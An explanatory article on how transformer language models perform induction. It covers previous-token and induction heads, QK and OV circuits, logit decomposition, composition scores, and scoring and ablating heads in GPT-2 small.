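# How transformer language models copy from earlier text, and how early features act directly on the output

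## What induction is, and how a transformer turns internal vectors into predictions

Induction is a behaviour of language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. If item A was followed by item B earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. Rare names show this well because they can't be predicted from English grammar. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, gave a model with 13 billion parameters the opening of the first Harry Potter book, in which the surname "Dursley" appears several times. At the name's later appearances, one component about halfway up the model took information from a place where the name had appeared before and raised the score for "Dursley". The same component predicted repeats of "Potters" and of the phrase "a small son".

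Olsson and colleagues also tracked predictions for individual words in the same passage during training. In one short, early stretch, the model gets much better at predicting the last piece of "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter". Both earlier uses of "Mrs" came before "Dursley", so repeating what followed "Mrs" last time gives the wrong answer. This mistake also suggests that the model is copying from earlier text, because we wouldn't expect a model that was simply reciting a famous book to make it.

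The usual notation for the pattern is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Each letter stands for a token, the unit of text that a model reads, which may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. "The Dursleys" takes four tokens in the models above, so they have to complete the name in pieces. In the strict form of the pattern, which is easier to define and test than looser forms, the second A is the same token as the first. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes looser forms in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. One component there matches line endings by their sound. At "gleam", it reads from the line break that followed "dream" and predicts another line break.

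Induction can't be explained by bigram statistics, a record learned in training of how often each token follows each other token. Those statistics give B the same probability after the second A as after the first, whereas induction makes B more likely after the second. Statistics for longer sequences would help only if they happened to cover the text in question, as they might for Harry Potter. To rule this out, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, ran a small two-layer model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The model's induction heads, the components that do this copying, still read from the right places. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows some 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so a model will rarely have useful statistics for a random pair. Olsson and colleagues later based their definition of an induction head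 on repeated random tokens, because random text also excludes a cruder kind of copying, in which a component repeats any earlier token that would be plausible next.

### From tokens to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers: stacks of layers that all work on one shared set of vectors. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has these dimensions:

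| Part | Size in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part | 12 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 (144 in all) |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 numbers |
| Width of one head's queries, keys and values | 64 numbers |
| Neurons per MLP layer | 3,072 |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 tokens |

Researchers count layers and heads from 0, so L5H1 is the second head of the sixth layer.

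Processing begins with a lookup. The embedding matrix, W_E, holds a vector of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The result is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. Every layer then reads the stream, computes something from it and adds its output back in. No layer overwrites the vector. A later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues report hints that some components do exactly this. After the last layer, the vector at any position is a running total:

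x_final = x_embed + (outputs of the 12 attention layers) + (outputs of the 12 MLP layers)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to explain neural networks by their internal computations, treats this sum as central to those attempts because it lets an analyst break the computation into additive parts.

An attention layer moves information between positions, using heads that operate in parallel. Standard code stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is mathematically equivalent to each head adding its own vector to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers.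 The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

Getting from the final vector to a prediction takes a few more operations. Final layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. The unembedding, W_U, then multiplies the normalised vector and returns one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. Put differently, each token has its own row of 768 numbers in W_U, and its logit is the dot product of that row with the normalised vector. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

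p(t) = exp(logit_t) / Σ_s exp(logit_s), with s running over the whole vocabulary

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities. Adding 1 to the first logit alone would multiply that token's odds against each of the others by e, about 2.7. Only the differences between logits affect the prediction, so a component that raises all of them equally has no effect on it.

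### What one attention head computes

An attention head performs two operations, which are easier to follow when written as separate circuits. Let the column vector x_i be the residual stream at position i, after the layer normalisation that GPT-2 applies at the start of each layer. The formulas omit biases, which add nothing essential.

The QK circuit settles where the head reads. Position i supplies a query, W_Q x_i, and every position j up to and including i supplies a key, W_K x_j. Both are 64 numbers long. The attention score is their dot product divided by the square root of 64:

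score_ij = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) / 8 = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / 8, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

At position i, a head can read only from position i and earlier positions. A softmax over these positions j turns the scores into attention weights a_ij, which are positive and sum to 1.

The OV circuit settles what the head writes. W_V compresses each vector from 768 numbers to 64, the attention weights mix the compressed vectors, and W_O expands the mixture to 768 numbers again:

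output_i = Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

W_QK and W_OV are both 768 by 768 matrices, but they pass information through only 64 dimensions, so one head deals with only a small part of the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formulas with vectors as rows, which reverses the order of every product. Elhage and colleagues use columns and leave out the division by 8.

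Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, once a head at position i attends to position j with a given weight, what it writes depends only on the vector at j, not on the token at i. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes errors in one-layer models. If a head reads from "keep" and raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". The separation helps with induction, because the QK circuit can find the right position whatever B is, and the OV circuit can copy whatever token is there.

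An analyst can run the model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. A head is nonlinear only in how it computes these weights, so in a model that has only attention layers, and with layer normalisation set aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

### How a logit splits into a sum

Since the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the unembedding can act on each term separately. Ferrando and colleagues write the logits at the last position as a sum of one term per attention head, one per MLP layer and one for the embedding. In GPT-2 small that makes 144 + 12 + 1 = 157 terms, plus a constant from the biases.

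For example, suppose the stream has only two numbers, a token's row of W_U is (2, 1), and there is no normalisation. If the embedding supplies (1, 0), a head writes (0, 3) and an MLP layer writes (−1, 1), the total is (0, 4) and the token's logit is 4. Calculated separately, the embedding contributes 2, the head 3 and the MLP layer −1, which also add up to 4.

Final layer normalisation is the one obstacle, because the standard deviation in its denominator depends on the whole vector. The remedy is to hold that number, σ, at the value it took on the text under study. What remains of the operation is linear apart from a constant offset, and the split goes through:

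logit_t = (1/σ) Σ_c (u_t · c) + constant

Here c runs over the vectors that the components wrote, and u_t is token t's row of W_U with the learned scale and mean subtraction folded in. Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit, and the terms sum exactly to the logit the model produced on that text. They do not give the effect of deleting a component, because deletion would also change σ and the output of every later layer that reads from that component.

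An MLP layer's output can be split further, into a sum of each neuron's activation times a fixed output vector, so each of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons has a direct contribution too. But a single neuron seldom represents a single concept. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model represents far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions, so that one neuron or head takes part in many of them. Researchers therefore use dictionary methods, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, to look for features, which are directions in activation space that each represent one concept.

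A single attention head can also do several jobs. Luger and colleagues found one in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the parts of long words, and attends from one line break to the previous one. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Neurons with several jobs can arise even in networks that have room for every feature.

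The final layer normalisation and the unembedding treat each position separately, so the prediction at position i is computed only from the final vector at that position. A component can therefore contribute directly to the logits only at the position where it writes. For example, a neuron that fires on the first "Dursley" in a text can add directly to the prediction of the next token, but its activation there adds nothing directly to the prediction at the second "Dursley", hundreds of words later.

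Elhage and colleagues illustrate the limit with a transformer that has no layers. Its logits are W_U W_E applied to the current token, so it can learn only bigram statistics, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". In larger transformers, the same direct path from embedding to unembedding is one term in the sum that produces the logits, and that term can still contribute only bigram statistics. MLP layers do not remove this limit, because they also work on one position at a time.

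Any information that a prediction uses from earlier text must therefore arrive through an attention head. In induction, the identity of B has to move from the position just after the first A to the vector at the second A. Once a head attends to B's position, an OV circuit that copies tokens will copy that information. Getting the head to attend there is harder, because the embedding of B contains no information about the token before it. A query built from A has nothing to match at B's position unless a head in an earlier layer has already written information about A there.

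## How two attention heads copy a token from earlier in the text

The missing information about A comes from a previous-token head, a head in an earlier layer that attends from every position to the position just before it. Suppose a text has A at position 7, B at position 8 and A again at position 20, where the model must predict the next token. Write e_A and e_B for the embeddings of the two tokens. The circuit works in three steps:

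1. At position 8, the previous-token head attends to position 7 and adds W_OV^prev e_A to the residual stream. The vector at position 8 is now e_B + W_OV^prev e_A, plus whatever other components have written. It encodes both "this token is B" and "the token before me was A".
2. At position 20, an induction head in a later layer computes its query from e_A. Its key at position 8 includes the part that the previous-token head added, so the attention score contains the term e_Aᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev e_A / 8. In a trained induction head this term is large when the two tokens are the same and small when they differ.
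3. The induction head therefore attends to position 8. Its OV circuit takes e_B from there and writes W_OV^ind e_B at position 20. If u_B is B's row of the unembedding, the head adds a · (u_B · W_OV^ind e_B) to B's logit, where a is the attention weight. Layer normalisation only rescales this.

The previous-token head can find the previous token by position alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that when position vectors are built from sine waves, moving one place along the text rotates the vector. A W_QK matrix containing the right rotation will therefore give the highest score to the position just before the current one.

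The induction head attends to B rather than to the first A, at position 7, because its W_K reads mainly the part of the stream that the previous-token head writes to and largely ignores a token's own embedding. Each key therefore mainly represents the preceding token. B's key matches the second A because it contains information about the first A, while the key at position 7 contains information about the token at position 6, which is usually not A. W_V has to read the token's own embedding, or the head would copy the information about A stored at B's position instead of B itself.

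Attention weights must sum to 1, so the head must attend somewhere even when the current token has not appeared before. In the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, it then attends to a special token at the start of the text. That token's value vector is small, so the head writes almost nothing. A plain attention map would still show strong attention to the start token, so Elhage and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of the value vector before plotting it.

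### Why one layer is not enough

A one-layer model has no earlier head to label B's position with A, and four short texts show that using positions doesn't make up for this. Induction predicts B after A B C D A and C D A B A, and D after C B A D A and A D C B A. In a model with one attention head and nothing else, multiplying (logit of B − logit of D) by the head's softmax denominator gives, for each text, a sum with one term per position. Each term depends only on which token is in that position. Together, the first two texts contain exactly the same combinations of token and position as the last two, so the two pairs must have the same total. The model therefore can't predict all four correctly, because that would require a positive total for the first pair and a negative one for the second.

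With several heads, the sums no longer have to balance, because each head has its own denominator, but still no head has information about which token came before which. For the general case, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky on the failure of one-layer transformers at this task.

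One-layer models can do something close to induction in special cases. The tokenizer that Elhage and colleagues used has a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads in one-layer models attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". This works only because the earlier token contains the whole name, so the head doesn't need information about the tokens before or after it.

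The limit applies to standard attention, in which each position's key comes from that position's own vector. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, note that fixing the first layer as a perfect previous-token head is equivalent to shifting the second layer's keys by one position. A single attention layer with shifted keys can therefore perform induction. A standard transformer has no built-in shift, so it needs a head in an earlier layer to produce one.

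### Three ways for one head to feed another

When a later head (head 2) reads what an earlier head (head 1) wrote, Elhage and colleagues call this composition. There are three kinds, because a head reads the stream through three matrices. Suppose head 2 at position i is scoring or reading position j.

| Kind | What head 1 feeds | Term it adds | Where head 1 read from |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-composition | Head 2's keys | x_iᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ x_k, in the score | Position k, while writing at j |
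| Q-composition | Head 2's queries | x_kᵀ (W_OV¹)ᵀ W_QK² x_j, in the score | Position k, while writing at i |
| V-composition | Head 2's values | W_OV² W_OV¹ x_k, in the output | Position k, while writing at j |

The superscripts 1 and 2 label the heads. Each term is also multiplied by head 1's attention weight on k, and the V-composition term by head 2's weight on j too. The score terms must still be divided by 8, and another score term involves head 1 on both the query and key sides.

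K- and Q-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes only what that head moves. With V-composition, the two heads therefore act like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is W_OV² W_OV¹. Two previous-token heads combined this way copy from two positions back. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers that could combine this way.

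Elhage and colleagues tested whether virtual heads mattered in a two-layer model by running it repeatedly with its attention patterns fixed. In the first of these runs, no head added its output to the stream. In each later run, every head added the output saved from the previous run, which allowed paths through one more head. The change in the model's loss, its average prediction error, from one run to the next therefore measures what the longer paths contribute. Paths through two heads made little difference. Because the attention patterns were fixed, this result is not evidence against K- or Q-composition.

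Induction normally uses K-composition, as in the three steps above. It can also use Q-composition if the model adds position vectors to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. At position 20, an earlier head attends to the first A by matching the token and copies the vector for position 7. The later head forms its query by rotating this vector forward one place, so it attends to position 8 and copies B.

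This second route requires more complex weights, because the earlier head must match tokens and copy positions, and the later head must add one to a position. K-composition needs only a head that always attends one place back, and several induction heads can share its output. Many models also can't use the positional route, at least in this simple form. Rotary position encoding, common in newer models, acts only on queries and keys, so there is no position vector in the stream to copy. Elhage and colleagues also trained their models without a position vector in the stream, and they report that K-composition with a previous-token head is the basic building block of induction heads in large models too.

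### Looking for the circuit in the weights

If head 2 reads from the part of the stream that head 1 writes to, the product of their matrices will be large relative to the matrices themselves. Elhage and colleagues use this to calculate a composition score for any pair of heads, without running the model on any text:

K-score = ‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The Q-score replaces W_QK² with its transpose, and the V-score replaces it with W_OV². A score can't exceed 1. For unrelated random matrices in a stream 768 numbers wide, it is about 1/√768, or 0.036, so a score of 0.1 would be well above chance. Elhage and colleagues subtract the value expected for random matrices before comparing heads, and most pairs of heads score below that value.

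The published chart of the two-layer model showed only one kind of composition, K-composition between a single previous-token head and the induction heads. The code behind the chart was later found to be wrong. It used a shortcut for multiplying matrices that holds for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm, so it calculated something closer to a test for induction than a general measure of composition. In the corrected chart, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

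A composition score reveals a connection between two heads but not what passes through it. The connection could just as well make a head avoid matching tokens. To test for copying, Elhage and colleagues follow the OV circuit all the way from embedding to unembedding:

M = W_U W_OV W_E

The entry of M in row t and column s is the amount that full attention to token s adds to the logit of token t. If the head copies, attending to a token should mostly raise that token's own logit, so the diagonal should be positive. M has an entry for every ordered pair of tokens, too many to inspect one by one, but its eigenvalues can summarise them. An eigenvector v of M, which satisfies M v = λ v, represents a weighted set of tokens. If its eigenvalue λ is positive, attending to that set raises the logits of the same set. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex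 ones. One summary is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, which is 1 when all of them are positive and close to 0 for a random matrix.

The calculation takes little compute because the products XY and YX have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so an analyst can use the 64 by 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O instead of M. Ten of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were clearly copying by this test, which matched what Elhage and colleagues saw in the largest entries of M.

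Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying, but not proof. For example, if the vocabulary has two tokens and M has rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4), the eigenvalues are 1 and 2, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The test also detects looser kinds of copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

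An induction head must also match tokens, and the same eigenvalue test applies to the K-composition term in its score, W_Eᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev W_E. Positive eigenvalues in this matrix mean that tokens tend to match themselves. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by its results on both tests, and the induction heads clustered in the corner where both are strongly positive. They discuss whether this is circular, since they first noticed these heads for their large K-composition. They answer that a large matrix product could have eigenvalues of any sign, and that its size doesn't make the OV circuits' eigenvalues positive either.

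All these tests rely on one head's output reaching the next unchanged, but in GPT-2 the MLP layers between the heads can transform it. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced an induction circuit in a small two-layer transformer and found that the second head's queries, keys and values came mostly through the first MLP layer. A direct product of the two heads' matrices would miss most of that connection. A low composition score in a model with MLP layers is therefore weak evidence that two heads don't work together. For the same reason, W_E only approximates what a later head receives.

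### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, to show how the match and the copying combine. At position 20 a head can attend to 20 positions. Suppose B's position has an attention score of 5 and the other 19 have a score of 0. The attention weight on B is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 19) = 148.4 / 167.4 ≈ 0.89

Suppose also that the OV circuit would add 12 to B's logit if the head gave B all its attention. This number is the copying gain. The head then adds 0.89 × 12 ≈ 10.6. If nothing else affects B, and the other 50,256 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary all have a logit of 0, B's probability is

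e^10.6 / (e^10.6 + 50,256) ≈ 45%

(The calculation uses unrounded values and ignores the small amounts the head copies from the other 19 positions.) Changing one number at a time gives:

| Match score | Positions | Copying gain | Attention to B | B's logit | B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 12 | 0.89 | 10.6 | 45% |
| 3 | 20 | 12 | 0.51 | 6.2 | 0.9% |
| 8 | 20 | 12 | 0.99 | 11.9 | 75% |
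| 5 | 20 | 10 | 0.89 | 8.9 | 12% |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 0.89 | 13.3 | 92% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 12 | 0.13 | 1.6 | 0.01% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 12 | 0.89 | 10.7 | 46% |

The match score, which comes from the QK circuit, controls how much of the gain reaches the output. Raising it further has little effect once attention is close to 1. With a gain of 12, even a perfect match gives B a probability of only 76%. The copying gain, which comes from the OV circuit, has no such limit. Longer texts need higher match scores because every extra position takes a little attention. Going from 20 positions to 1,000 requires a match score about 4 points higher for the same result.

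In a real model, the other logits aren't 0 and several induction heads may act at once, so a head with a gain well below 12 can still determine which token the model predicts.

### Longer matches and conflicting successors

Often A has appeared several times with different tokens after it. If A appeared twice before in the example above, followed once by B and once by C, and both positions score 5, each position gets an attention weight of 0.47. The logits for B and C are then about 5.7 each, and each token's probability falls to about 0.6%. If B followed both times, the two weights would add up and B's probability would reach 62%. Splitting the attention equally between B and C halves the logit each receives, but because the output softmax is exponential, each probability falls by far more than half.

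One way to settle the conflict is to match more than one token. If the text now reads "X A", an earlier "X A B" is better evidence of what comes next than an earlier "Y A C". In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) worked out what an induction circuit computes when it can match the last k tokens. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and older language models predicted text by counting n-grams.

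They build the circuit by hand in a two-layer attention-only transformer. The first layer has k heads, which copy the tokens 1, 2, … k places back into separate parts of the vector at each position. The second layer has a single head, which compares the last k tokens of the text with the k tokens before each earlier position j. Each agreement adds to the score:

s_j = sum of β_r over every r from 1 to k for which the r-th most recent token of the text equals the token r places before j

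The probability of token m is then the share of attention that goes to positions containing m:

P(m) = Σ_{j: x_j = m} exp(s_j) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Suppose k = 2 and the text ends in "X A". Earlier, it contains "X A B" once, "Y A C" three times, and ten other positions where neither preceding token matches. With β = 2 for both preceding tokens, the full match has a weight of e⁴ = 54.6, the three partial matches e² = 7.4 each, and the others 1 each. B gets about 63% of the total weight and C about 26%. With β = 5, B gets 98%. With β = 0, the preceding tokens don't matter, and B gets 1/14.

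At very large β, the head counts only what followed exact matches. This works badly for long contexts, because most of them have not occurred earlier in the text. At moderate β, the head also uses partial matches. This is similar to Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a method from older n-gram models that mixes predictions from contexts of different lengths in fixed proportions. In the attention version, the proportions depend on the text. Full matches get most of the weight when there are any, and shorter matches get it when there are none. Unlike Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, the attention version also counts matches where an older token agrees but the most recent one doesn't.

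A token marking the beginning of the text adds a second kind of smoothing. In this construction, it receives a fixed amount of attention and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary, as if every token had already followed the current context α times. Suppose there are five possible tokens and α = 1. If the context has appeared twice before and B followed it both times, B gets a probability of (2 + 1) / (2 + 5), or 43%, instead of 100%. The start token in Elhage and colleagues' models also receives spare attention, but there the head writes almost nothing when attending to it.

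D'Angelo and colleagues compared the hand-built circuit with trained models on sequences of five symbols, where each symbol depended on the two before it and the rules changed from one sequence to the next. A standard two-layer transformer, with MLPs and layer normalisation, learned the same arrangement. Its first-layer heads copied from one and two places back, and its second layer attended to both full and partial matches. In a version of the task where contexts ending in the same symbol tended to have similar successors, the hand-built circuit predicted as well as the fully trained models, even though only β₁ and β₂ were trained. Training made β₁ larger than β₂, so a match on the most recent symbol counted for more. D'Angelo and colleagues don't claim to have proved that this weighting is the best possible.

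The simplest member of this family, the statistical induction head, matches one token and averages over what followed it earlier in the text. Gibson and colleagues reduce it to two numbers. The first, δ, sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous position. The second, β, sets how strongly the second layer attends to positions labelled with the current token. When both are large, the head gives each token a probability equal to how often it has followed the current one in this text. If the current token is A, and B has followed it three times and C once, the head gives B 75% and C 25%.

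Both constructions use attention shares directly as probabilities. GPT-2 instead adds a head's output to the logits, which is why the even split between B and C in the earlier calculation left both with so little probability. The standard transformer that D'Angelo and colleagues trained also predicts through logits, but it still came close to the right frequencies, so its other components presumably compensate. These experiments don't test whether the same happens in GPT-2, whose vocabulary is 10,000 times larger.

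### What small trained models confirm

A construction only proves that a circuit is possible, so Muşat and colleagues tested whether training finds it. They used about the smallest model that could contain the circuit, two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. Every input was a list of items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again. The model had to give that item's label. After training, the researchers rewrote the weight matrices in terms of tokens and positions, which gives a complete description of the model. One diagonal stripe dominated each matrix. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the current item against what the first had copied, and the output layer output the token that the second had retrieved.

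They then analysed a simplified version of the model mathematically. If all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred directions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of these grew large: one for attending to the previous position, one for matching and one for output. Training only these three gave nearly the same learning curve, if anything slightly faster.

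During training, the three parts develop in the reverse of the order the model uses them in. Output develops first, because even untrained attention returns an average of the whole list, which includes the correct label. Matching develops next, helped by a faint trace of each item at its label's position. Attention to the previous position develops last. Muşat and colleagues prove that the parts develop in this order when the input vectors are at right angles to each other, and that the training time needed grows with the square of the number of pairs.

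The squared growth doesn't hold for other tasks. For sequences in which each of ten symbols keeps recurring, Gibson and colleagues derive a time that grows roughly in proportion to N/log N, where N is the length of the sequence, and their experiments with simplified models support this. The difference probably arises because each item in the labelling task appears only once before the question, so a longer list adds distractors but no more evidence. In both analyses, matching develops faster than attention to the previous position.

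Gonon and colleagues replaced the vocabulary with random vectors, drawn afresh for each example so that models could not memorise them. The last vector in the context is a noisy or transformed version of an earlier vector, and the model has to output the vector that came after that earlier one. They trained models built like Llama 3 (Meta's 2024 model family) and GPT-2, with 2 to 32 layers and up to 1,024 vectors of context. Every model that solved the task had previous-token heads and, in a later layer, induction heads. Both types appeared just as the error fell sharply.

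The circuit also worked on different data. Gonon and colleagues froze the attention layers of a model trained on random vectors, gave it new input and output layers, and trained only those to classify handwritten characters from a few examples. The modified model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation a new model needed. Four kinds of network without attention, matched for size and computation, did much worse on the random-vector task even after 30 times as many training steps.

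In a simplified version of the task with exact matches and no noise, Gonon and colleagues found that the matching weights kept growing during training, so attention concentrated more and more on the single correct position. Attention to any other position is an error in this task. They prove this outcome only under several conditions, and some of their runs did not reach the predicted solution in the time allowed. D'Angelo and colleagues found soft matching instead, because the successors in their task are random and partial matches therefore carry useful evidence.

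Training can also produce other circuits from the same parts. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by a fixed set of rules, each giving the probabilities of moving from one of ten symbols to the next. The models memorised the rules when there were fewer than about 94, and developed induction heads when there were more. For sets of up to roughly 7,000 rules (an extrapolated figure), however, continued training would eventually replace induction with memorisation.

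The mature memorising circuit also begins with attention to the previous position. Its second layer spreads its attention over the whole text, and the resulting average identifies which rule produced the sequence. When Gibson and colleagues replaced that average with one from a sequence produced by another rule, the model's predictions followed the other rule. A previous-token head is therefore not enough to show that a model performs induction.

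## Finding the induction heads in a model and testing what they do

Composition scores miss any connection between heads that runs through an MLP layer, so analysts usually look for induction heads by their behaviour in a model like GPT-2 small. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, both measured on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of whatever token it attends to (copying). Prefix matching depends on the QK circuit and copying on the OV circuit, so a head can have either property without the other.

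### Scoring every head on repeated random tokens

In GPT-2 small, the search takes four steps:

1. Draw 50 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the rarest. Put a start-of-text marker at position 0, the tokens at positions 1 to 50, and the same tokens in the same order at positions 51 to 100.
2. Run the model once and save the attention weights of all 144 heads.
3. For each head, average the attention weight from position i to position i − 49, for every i from 51 to 100. This is the prefix-matching score.
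4. For each head, multiply its output by the unembedding and calculate how much of the rise in logits goes to the attended token. This is the copying score.

Averaging over about ten random sequences makes both scores steadier. A head that gives all its attention to the right position has a prefix-matching score of 1, and one that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions scores about 0.014. You can also use the same attention weights to identify other kinds of head. A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier copy of the current token, so its weights from i to i − 50 are high, while a previous-token head has high weights from i to i − 1.

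Olsson and colleagues score heads on 25 random tokens repeated four times. Coding their description literally may lead to two mistakes. In their appendix, they describe the attended token as the one before the earlier match, but the rest of the paper makes clear that it should be the one after. They also describe the score as an average of attention weights, although in the fourth copy a head can divide its attention among three earlier matches. A plain average could never exceed 0.5, and they report scores as high as 0.94, so they presumably add up the weights on all the matches before averaging. Using only two copies avoids this second problem.

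The copying score is computed by passing the head's output directly through the unembedding, subtracting the mean of the resulting logits (since only differences between logits matter), and setting negative values to zero. The score then compares the rise for the attended token with the rise for all the tokens in the sequence. It ranges from −1 (the head raises only other tokens) to 1 (it raises only the attended token).

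How a head copies depends partly on the model. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) points out in *Reading Without a Reader* that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. The Pythia models learn two separate matrices. A GPT-2 head can therefore copy a token by passing on its embedding almost unchanged, while a Pythia head has to convert the embedding into the form the unembedding reads.

In small attention-only models, both scores agree well with the eigenvalue tests on the weights. This gives some reason to trust the scores in models with MLP layers, where the eigenvalue tests are less reliable.

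### Choosing a threshold

Heads don't divide neatly into those that perform induction and those that don't. A prefix-matching threshold of 0.3 is more than 20 times the score for evenly spread attention, but it is still a convention. A threshold on the copying score can exclude heads that are clearly doing something similar to induction, as three heads from Olsson and colleagues' model with 13 billion parameters show:

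| What the head does on meaningful text | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Copies repeated names and phrases | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps translate between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches lines of the same category | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head attends to the word in the earlier sentence that should come next in the translation. It doesn't always raise the logit of the right word directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. A copying threshold of 0.3 would exclude this head. The third head works on lists with lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category.

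A threshold based on rank can also let in heads that do nothing. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained models with the GPT-2 architecture and measured attention to the 21 positions from ten before to ten after a token's earlier occurrence. They counted a head as an induction head if its attention score was highest at the position just after that occurrence. By this rule, one model had four induction heads before training and 20 after. If each of the model's 144 heads peaked at a random position, about seven would pass, so chance could explain the four found before training.

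The number of induction heads is also a poor guide to how strongly a model performs induction. When Mistry and colleagues doubled the size of the position vectors, the number of heads fell from 20 to 13, but the average induction score of the remaining heads more than doubled.

### The heads in GPT-2

The heads usually cited in the released GPT-2 small come from a study by Kevin Wang and colleagues of how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They identified L5H5 and L6H9 as induction heads, and L2H2 and L4H11 as previous-token heads. Later work on the same model also treats L5H1 as an induction head. These numbers apply only to the released weights, because a new training run can put the same function in different heads. The heads that Mistry and colleagues found in their own version include L7H3 and L8H4.

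In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reported likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly in the middle and later layers. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, head L21H20 attended to the correct token at almost every position in a repeated paragraph of Harry Potter. The depth of induction heads varies between models. They are in the last layer of Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of their models with 24 and 40 layers.

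### Testing heads by ablation

A high score describes what a head does but leaves open whether the model's predictions depend on it. To test this, the analyst ablates the head, which means replacing its output and measuring how much the loss changes. There are three common replacements:

| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | An output of zero is neutral for later layers |
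| Mean | The head's average output over many texts | The average carries no information about this text and is a normal input for later layers |
| Resample | The head's output on another, randomly chosen text | The other text is a fair comparison and has no relevant content in common |

For example, suppose a head always writes between 9 and 11 in some direction, and later layers rely on a value of about 10. Only the small variation carries information about the text. Zero ablation removes the whole value and may damage the model badly, whereas mean ablation changes it by at most 1. Now suppose another head writes either 0 or 10, equally often. Its mean is 5, a value that later layers never normally receive. Resampling gives them 0 or 10, which are both normal, but about half the time the new value is the same as the original, so the analyst has to average over many samples.

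Resampling needs particular care with induction heads. If the replacement output comes from another sequence of repeated tokens, it will raise the logit of a wrong token. The model's loss then increases both because the head's useful output is missing and because the replacement is misleading.

Researchers who ablate a head also have to decide how much later layers can change in response. Olsson and colleagues describe a full ablation, in which everything after the head recomputes, and a pattern-preserving ablation, in which they set the head's output to zero but freeze all the attention weights at their values from a normal run. Their main results use the pattern-preserving version. It shows the effect of removing an induction head, but it can hide the effect of removing a previous-token head, because the frozen weights keep the induction head attending to the right place.

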